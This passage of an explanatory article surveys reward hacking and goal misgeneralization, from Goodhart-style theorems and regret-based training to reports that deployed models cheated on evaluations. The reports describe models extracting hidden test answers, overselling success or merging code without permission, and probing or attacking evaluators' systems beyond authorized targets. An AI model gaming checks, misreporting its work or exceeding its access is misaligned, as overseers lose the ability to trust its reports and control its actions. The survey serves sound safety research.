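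For a real system, then, the damage depends on how bad the omitted attribute can get and on whether the machine can make it that bad. A recommender whose objective omits diversity may bore its users. The worst case is much worse for a grid agent whose score leaves out public safety. The theorem also assumes that the machine finishes optimizing and that nobody changes the proxy before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that well-timed revisions to the proxy can prevent the loss.

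### Proxies that never mislead

The overoptimization theorem covers machines that push a proxy to its limit in a world of tradeoffs. Skalse and colleagues need neither condition. They ask whether raising a proxy could ever make things worse, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

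$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ is a policy's expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ is its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are unhackable if no policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another policy. The recommender's proxy is hackable because it ranks $(7,7,1,1)$ above $(5,5,5,5)$.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but this proxy is unhackable because the robot never earns more reward for cleaning a set of rooms that the owner values less. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning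 the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

Rounding can go wrong in the same way. A reward of 1 for each room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot wrongly prefers the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, to the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues say that, as a rule of thumb, designers can leave details out if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail they include.

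Such safe simplifications disappear once the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there. If each policy is a point with these visit counts as its coordinates, the expected return under a given reward function rises fastest in one direction, which is the same at every point. When this direction differs between the true reward and the proxy, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and a robot that can adjust its probabilities slightly can take that step. Skalse and colleagues show that the result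 still holds if the robot is limited to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that hardly randomize.

If the machine must choose from a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Even then, the guarantee has limited practical use. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies it ranked differently become tied, but designers who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy.

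The same 2026 paper extends the impossibility result to agents that have a correct reward but a slightly wrong model of how the world responds to their actions. On large sets of policies, such an agent will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Limiting these agents to a finite list of policies does not restore the guarantee.

These results are about what could happen, so two rewards count as hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever find the policies they rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. In their example, a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty makes a dishwashing reward hackable, even though a dishwashing robot's failure to find that policy is not a concern.

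Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan offer a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one in use now. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives their condition: the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Leaving the correlation requirement aside, the recommender would meet this condition, because it starts at 16 and ends at 14.1. If it had started from a ranking worth 12, the same final state would be an improvement. This definition is closer to what a company wants to know, but it makes whether a proxy counts as hackable depend on how good the reference policy was.

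### The information a safe objective must carry

Most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, as Marklund and colleagues point out, and designers can usually patch an exploit once they see it. Their theorem concerns a very capable agent that nobody has a chance to patch. They estimate how much designers would have to tell such an agent in advance to keep it from causing a catastrophe.

A *consequentialist* objective scores only the outcome and ignores how the agent brought it about. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they match what a person would have done. People use consequentialist objectives to get results they do not know how to achieve. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but for the same reason cannot check in advance which methods the agent might use.

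Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. They call the best value such an agent can achieve the *contemporary value*, because the agent leaves the world roughly as people had it. For the grid agent, the contemporary value is the value of the grid as the company's staff run it without AI.

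The other is an agent that knows the world perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized the output of a random network fed by its cameras might make the world uninhabitable. Such an agent's expected value is called the *primordial value*. The designer sets a safety threshold between the primordial value (plus half its standard deviation) and the contemporary value, and performance below this threshold counts as catastrophic. If the threshold is set at the contemporary value, even an expected result slightly worse than doing nothing counts as catastrophic, though it need not be a disaster in the everyday sense.

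The theorem gives a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

$V$ is the safety threshold and $\varepsilon$ is the baseline term, the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. The expression in brackets grows with the number of bits it takes to single out a safe outcome. But the agent may not be able to reach that outcome, so the designer has to name alternatives. If each outcome is reachable one time in a million, the designer needs a list of about a million safe outcomes, which is why the formula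 divides by $p$.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the brackets come to

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33\text{ bits}.$$

Dividing by a $p$ of one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. If people supplied this information by choosing between pairs of examples selected without regard to their preferences, they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, since each choice carries at most one bit. That would be expensive, but a large company could afford it.

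Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They suggest that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of them. Other inputs to the formula show what this would require:

| Baseline term | Highest attainability | Information needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
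| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3.4 trillion | 1 terabyte |

Lowering the baseline term from one in a hundred to one in a billion makes the bound only about six times larger. For the brackets alone to reach a terabyte, the baseline term would have to be around $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. It is probably not that small, even if outcomes are terabyte-long records and only a small fraction of them are safe, because each safe record should have a huge number of equally safe variants. Records of a year on the grid, for example, can differ in billions of timestamps and sensor readings that nobody cares about.

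### How far the bound's assumptions hold

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout was terrible learns nothing about another blackout that differs by a single log entry. No real set of preferences is like this, and a machine that learns from examples relies on the rewards of similar outcomes being related.

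Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version of their result, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with rewards identical within a group and independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the chance of reaching the most reachable group. They argue that grouping would not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally reachable. In their calculation, the outcomes in a group are either all reachable in a given environment or all unreachable, so a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

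This is hard to believe for the grid agent. Each record in which the grid runs normally contains a particular set of weather readings, so it is very hard to reach because the weather has to turn out exactly that way. But an agent trying to keep the grid running normally could do so in nearly any weather, so the group of records as a whole is easy to reach. If the company values all these records about equally, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound drops to 2.3 bits. With a bound that low, the theorem no longer shows that a safe objective is hard to write, though it doesn't show that writing one would be easy.

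The theorem also assumes that the designer writes the proxy knowing nothing about the agent's environment except what the true reward reveals, which is why the designer has to list so many alternatives. The utility company's engineers know their grid well and could rule out most of the list before starting. If they knew exactly what the agent could bring about, they would only need to describe one safe result it could achieve. But they would not know what a more capable agent might discover, so the assumption is closest to true for an agent that finds strategies no engineer has thought of.

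The theorem also requires that what people want be independent of what is achievable. This seems doubtful, since people tend to form their preferences among the things they can get, and many of the safest outcomes are close to how they already live. The theorem's agent is also a perfect maximizer, which real systems are not. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a suitably limited agent can do better than the contemporary value even with a poor proxy.

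The bound would be alarming if outcomes were very hard to reach, their values were unrelated, and the designers were ignorant of the agent's surroundings. Marklund and colleagues make it plausible that the designers of a far more capable agent would be in roughly this position, but they do not measure $p$ or the baseline term for any actual system. Their underlying point depends less on the numbers. A fixed objective has to work in situations its designers knew nothing about, and the agent will know more about those situations than they did.

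### Reward hacking by deployed models

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that people had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They cited experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. By 2026, coding agents were reward hacking in many kinds of tests and in ordinary use.

*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to the theory. A user judges an agent's work by a public score and keeps asking for a higher one. The score is calculated from a file whose correct answers are in the agent's workspace. A hidden evaluation measures whether the work itself has improved. In a preliminary classification task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within ten rounds. The user's request was misspecified because it asked for a higher score when the user wanted a better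 program.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of what the model can do. Goodhart's law applied to the evaluation itself, since passing the tests was no longer good evidence of ability.

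Adding what a written objective left out may not stop a model from exploiting it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results from an earlier METR experiment in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when it was asked not to reward hack. These differences may be mostly due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. They were clear enough, but they could not change the score that had shaped the model in training. The survey also reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 followed the grading algorithm over human instructions when the two conflicted, and did so more as training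 went on.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models must find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. When asked afterwards about their cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time. These results are weak evidence of how often models cheat in everyday use, because an unsolvable task brings out behaviour that easier work might never reveal.

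Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its own staff. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously oversold its success, for example by claiming that tests had passed when it had never run them. In 1.9%, it seriously weakened the review of its work, for example by merging code without permission. Another language model judged the sessions, so the percentages depend on how it interpreted a long rubric. They also don't show why the agents behaved this way. But an agent trained on whether its work looks finished has an incentive to make it look finished even when it isn't, and users who rely on its summary may not notice.

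Much of this remains more annoying than dangerous. One of Rogero's examples is a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them noticeably often. At the other extreme, in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

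The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, though the theory might suggest they would, since they optimize better. AISI found no clear trend, and the studies in Rogero's survey have conflicting results. Training and safeguards also differ between models. A capable model that rarely cheats can still do more damage when it does.

Developers have reduced particular kinds of known cheating. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorized to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

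## When a goal learned in training fails in new conditions

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training score is correct, as the grid agent that learned to prevent alarms illustrates. Training makes behaviour that scored well in a limited range of situations more likely, but it does not copy the score into the agent. Two agents that behave the same way in those situations therefore earn the same score, even if their goals differ.

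Such agents behave differently only after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use. Things that always occurred together may stop doing so, as alarms and outages did when the company installed more sensitive sensors. Rare situations may become common, and the agent's own actions may take it into situations unlike those it learned from.

A learned goal can also fail when something that stayed constant throughout training changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables when a woman wanted to see her friends. During the pandemic, it keeps urging her to meet them at restaurants and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. Designers can vary the features they think of, but many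 others stay constant in every training set, such as the absence of a major world war.

### Three sources of training error

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that trained models practically never satisfy their objective, even a perfectly specified one. They start from a standard result in statistics. Let $\mathcal{L}(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ over all the situations it will meet in use, where a lower loss is better. Four models matter:

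- $f^*$ is the best model possible.
- $f_{\text{class}}$ is the best model that the chosen kind of network can represent.
- $f_{\text{data}}$ is the network of that kind that does best on the training data.
- $\hat f$ is the network that the training algorithm actually delivers.

The shortfall of the delivered model then splits into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f)-\mathcal{L}(f^*)=\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat f)-\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{data}})-\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{class}})-\mathcal{L}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

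Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are finite and often biased. Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights. If the four losses, from $f^*$ to $\hat f$, are 2%, 3%, 8% and 10%, the approximation error is 1 percentage point, the estimation error 5 and the optimization error 2.

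Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most consequential of the three. The other two errors keep a model from fully reaching its objective, whereas training on a sample replaces the objective with a slightly different one. Far more functions fit a finite sample than fit the world, and deep learning tends to pick simple ones. A vision model trained mostly on images of insects on leaves may rely on the leaves and miss an insect on an unusual background.

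They infer from this that no developer can reliably build an intended goal into a system, however good the specification. They add that the remaining gap could trigger Goodhart's law under strong optimization. Since nobody can tell in advance where that would begin, they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

The claim that some error always remains is hard to dispute. (They wrongly treat all three parts of the error as nonnegative. Optimization error can be negative, because a model whose training stops early sometimes does better on new data than the exact best fit to the old data.) But inferring a wrong goal from that error needs more support. A model that mislabels one image in a million has an error above zero, but nobody would say it was pursuing a different goal. The formula measures the size of the error, not whether the mistakes are scattered or all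 serve some other goal.

### Failures of capability and failures of goal

Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, and it was rewarded for each correct visit and penalised for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and no longer did anything competently, which is a failure of capability.

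The researchers then restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it kept following the bot and incurring penalties. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. Nobody had ever rewarded it for following anyone. Because of this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

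In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) say this failure occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but gets low reward and appears to optimize a different reward. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well.

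Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure the difference by calculating how probable a path through a small grid would be if it came from an agent seeking some square, and how probable if it came from a device following a fixed rule. They put the probability of being an agent at 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and at 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching how the policy behaves.

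### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games from a collection called Procgen. Procgen generates new levels automatically so that agents cannot succeed by memorizing moves.

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

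The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimate was high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. To see whether the two parts had learned the same thing, the researchers made the end wall passable. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Apparently the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to get the coin.

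In a maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Researchers also trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. These mice kept using location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

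In a second maze game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with the same experience might well have chosen the gem.

In the last game, the agent collected keys and spent them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory.

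Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring benefits more often along the way. Collecting keys is an example, since the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

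### Shifts that the agent causes

In these games, the experimenters changed the conditions, but an agent can also change them itself. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which monsters chase an agent as it collects apples. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point if a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns no points, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps.

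By the later steps, the agent had often destroyed every monster. It kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had seen the world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. An agent managing a power grid could fail the same way if it became so good at preventing outages that the grid entered a calm state the agent had rarely seen in training.

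In another of their grid worlds, an agent got reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. This agent never stopped learning. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the world and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero, the trees died out permanently, so further learning could not help.

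One could also say that this agent did not know how trees regrow, which would make its failure partly one of capability. Either way, in the version where the damage was permanent, the agent learned from the consequences too late. Maier and colleagues call the general problem *performativity*, in which a system changes the data it will face by influencing its environment, as when a recommender changes what its users like. They expect the effect to grow as systems become more influential.

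### Why a good average permits a wrong goal

The CoinRun results suggest that a few randomly placed coins are enough to prevent the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when a few are not enough. They call each configuration of an environment a *level*, such as a maze layout with the cheese in a particular place. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy, such as reaching the corner.

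A level separates the proxy from the true goal by $C$ if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. A maze with the cheese in the corner does not separate them, because every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that separate the two, and $\beta$ the share of levels in use that do. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

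Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average return over the training levels. Real training only gets close to this, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may produce any policy whose average return is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one of these policies pursues the proxy on every level and loses more than $\beta C$ in use.

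Take $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=0.8$. On 99% of the training levels, the policy that follows the proxy loses nothing. On the remaining 1% it can lose at most the whole return of 1, so its average loss in training is at most

$$0.99\times 0+0.01\times 1=0.01.$$

That is within the tolerance, so the policy counts as nearly best. Suppose every level in use separates the goals by 0.8. The same policy then loses more than 0.8 on average, most of what it could have gained. If only half the levels did so, it would still lose more than 0.4.

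The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Training might find a policy with the true goal, which scores slightly higher. But the difference is at most a hundredth of the return, and a simpler proxy may be easier to learn.

### Minimizing the worst-case regret

*Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable return on the same level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

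Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that training should minimize regret against an adversary that picks the levels. For each policy, the adversary chooses the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy that does best under this treatment:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

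In the example, the proxy does no harm in 99% of levels, but the adversary would present only the rest, where pursuing the proxy conflicts with the intended goal. The policy's regret would then exceed 0.8, far above the tolerance of 0.01, so training would rule it out.

This is guaranteed to work when the agent can observe which level it is in, because some policy is then optimal on every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in use. If the agent cannot observe everything about its level, there may be no policy that is optimal on every level, and the bound then rises to $\varepsilon$ plus the lowest achievable worst-case regret.

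Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The cheese was usually in the corner of the maze in one game and usually on a dish in another, and the third game had keys and chests. They trained agents with no separating levels and with shares ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training drew levels at random from this fixed mixture. The alternatives kept a store of levels on which the agent had high estimated regret and trained on those more often. The more flexible version also created new levels by making small edits to stored ones.

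Standard training misgeneralized in the corner and keys games until about 10% of levels distinguished between the goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough. In the corner game, every regret-based method generalized correctly at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The editing method did well in all three games at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, which they computed with a separate algorithm.

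That last condition matters because nobody has such an algorithm for most real tasks. Without one, the methods used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level as their estimate of the best possible return. In the keys game, an agent with the wrong goal rarely got a high return by chance when chests were scarce, so this estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked smaller than it was. The editing method then did worse than standard training. The experiments support the theorem where training can find separating levels and measure regret well, but they also show that present methods often cannot do both.

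### Regret compared with worst-case return

A simpler cautious approach would be to maximize the return on the worst level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this can fail when some levels offer little return whatever the agent does. The following figures, which are not from their paper, show why. In the third maze, the cheese is behind a solid wall.

| Maze | Best possible return | Policy that seeks the cheese | Policy that seeks the corner | Regret of the corner policy |
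|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have a worst-case return of 0, because neither can reach cheese behind a wall, so worst-case return gives no reason to prefer the policy that seeks the cheese. Worst-case regret is 0 for that policy and 0.85 for the other. Neither policy has any regret in the maze where the cheese is unreachable, so the 0.85 comes from a maze where the policy's goal affects its return.

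Worst-case return can be a better criterion than worst-case regret when no policy is best everywhere and the absolute damage matters. Suppose a grid controller cannot tell a normal day from an emergency, and the highest achievable return is 1 on normal days and 0.2 in emergencies. One policy gets 0.7 on normal days and 0.2 in emergencies. Another gets 1 on normal days and 0 in emergencies. Worst-case regret is 0.3 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second policy, which lets the grid collapse in an emergency. A company that cared most about avoiding collapse would maximize worst-case return instead, which selects the first.

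Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, has a related method called *distributionally robust optimization*. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend it for autonomous systems that have to cope with surges in demand, failing sensors and disruptions that arrive together. It chooses a decision rule $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(P_0)}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[C(\theta,x)]$$

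where $C(\theta,x)$ is the cost of the rule in situation $x$ and $P_0$ is the distribution the designers expect. The *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{P}(P_0)$ contains the other distributions they consider plausible. They might include every distribution within a certain statistical distance of $P_0$, or every one with a similar average and spread. With ordinary costs, the method guards against the worst average outcome in the set. If the cost is regret and the set contains every distribution, it becomes minimax regret.

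The size of the set determines how much protection it gives. In the example with 1% separating levels, suppose the designers allow for that share to rise to at most 5%. The loss from using the proxy is then no more than 0.05 in the worst case they consider, so they might accept the proxy. They would see the loss of more than 0.8 only if their set included a world made up of separating levels. But a set that includes everything can make a system too cautious to be of much use. Dai and colleagues suggest setting the size from past periods of stress and reporting expected and worst-case results side by side. But past stress is a poor guide to a change that has never happened before.

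### What the guarantee requires

Minimax regret can be used without knowing the proxy in advance, but training must be able to reach situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. When no training level distinguished them, the methods of Abdel Sadek and colleagues failed, except for versions that could edit an ordinary level into one that did. Such an edit is easy in a maze, where moving the cheese is enough, but simulating a pandemic's effect on people's social lives before one has happened is much harder. If no such situation is available before deployment, the agent needs some other protection, such as asking a human expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

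The reward must also be correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in unusual cases. If the reward is wrong in some cases, an adversary that searches for high regret would lead the agent to them and train it to maximize the wrong reward.

Human feedback makes this condition especially hard to meet. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) considers a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label in training is right, the system might learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals produce different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The engineer would mislabel that code, so adding it to the training data would reward the wrong goal.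 Minimax regret does not help here unless someone has a better way to check the code.

### Ambiguity between goals

Friedl and colleagues derive this from a general result about ambiguous training. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every distribution used in training. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for one is very bad for the other. The result assumes that training may produce any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the specified objective and a substantially divergent goal, training may therefore produce an agent that pursues the divergent goal outside those distributions.

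This covers a different case from the theorem about average return. In that theorem, 1% of the levels favoured the true goal, and a perfect training algorithm would have found it, so misgeneralization was possible because training was imperfect. In an ambiguous environment, neither perfect training nor more data of the same kind can ensure that the system learns the true goal.

The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, mainly the assumption that training might produce any of the best-performing agents. Real training algorithms are much more likely to produce some agents than others, and these might be the ones with the intended goal. So the result shows that training can't guarantee the intended goal, but a wrong goal may still be very unlikely. The result also covers only training that judges agents by their behaviour, so a method that examined a network's internal workings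 might tell two goals apart before they led to different actions.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how learned goals generalise. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first.

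The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that were not part of the second goal. When the goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the result considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted an agent's choices from its training history, including for kinds of training the model had not been fitted to.

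This is some evidence that designers could learn to predict which goal an ambiguous environment will produce. But the details may not carry over from one system to another. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line.

### Evidence beyond small environments

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. All the examples Hadshar found were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and none had caused harm in the real world. The examples also showed only how the systems behaved, and that behaviour may come from a rule of thumb that looks like a goal.

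Hadshar adds that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from incompetence. A medical system that has learned to associate rulers in photographs with malignant tumours is, in practice, bad at finding tumours, and a hospital would be unlikely to use it. This is reassuring only if someone tests the system on photographs where the rulers are misleading, because a system can seem to work well until conditions change, as the CoinRun agent did until someone moved the coin.

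Much of this criticism still applies. Shah and colleagues had said that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples give little idea of how common the failure is. Brown and Young deliberately chose a toy setting.

The early examples from language models are less clear than those from games. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the model asked for both values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" The mistake was harmless, but it occurred without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues also considered OpenAI's InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative because few training questions were harmful. But OpenAI had told the people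 who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favoured such advice, which would make this a case of misspecification.

More recent work has found unintended generalization in larger models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model becomes broadly misaligned after further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice. Emergent misalignment shows that training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject it covers, but it is not a clean example of a correct specification failing, because the training data contained bad advice. A closer example is a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Even there, the model may have started refusing fewer harmful requests because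 it lost a habit, without acquiring a new goal.

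## How language-model agents lose their assigned objective during a task

People usually give a language-model agent its objective in words. The company that deploys the agent writes a *system prompt*, which the model receives first, and users add requests as the work goes on. The model reads the system prompt together with everything that has happened since, so after a few hours the prompt may be one page among hundreds of pages of emails, error messages and the agent's own earlier output. The agent can then stop following its objective even though nobody has retrained it or changed its instructions.

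### Whose instructions prevail

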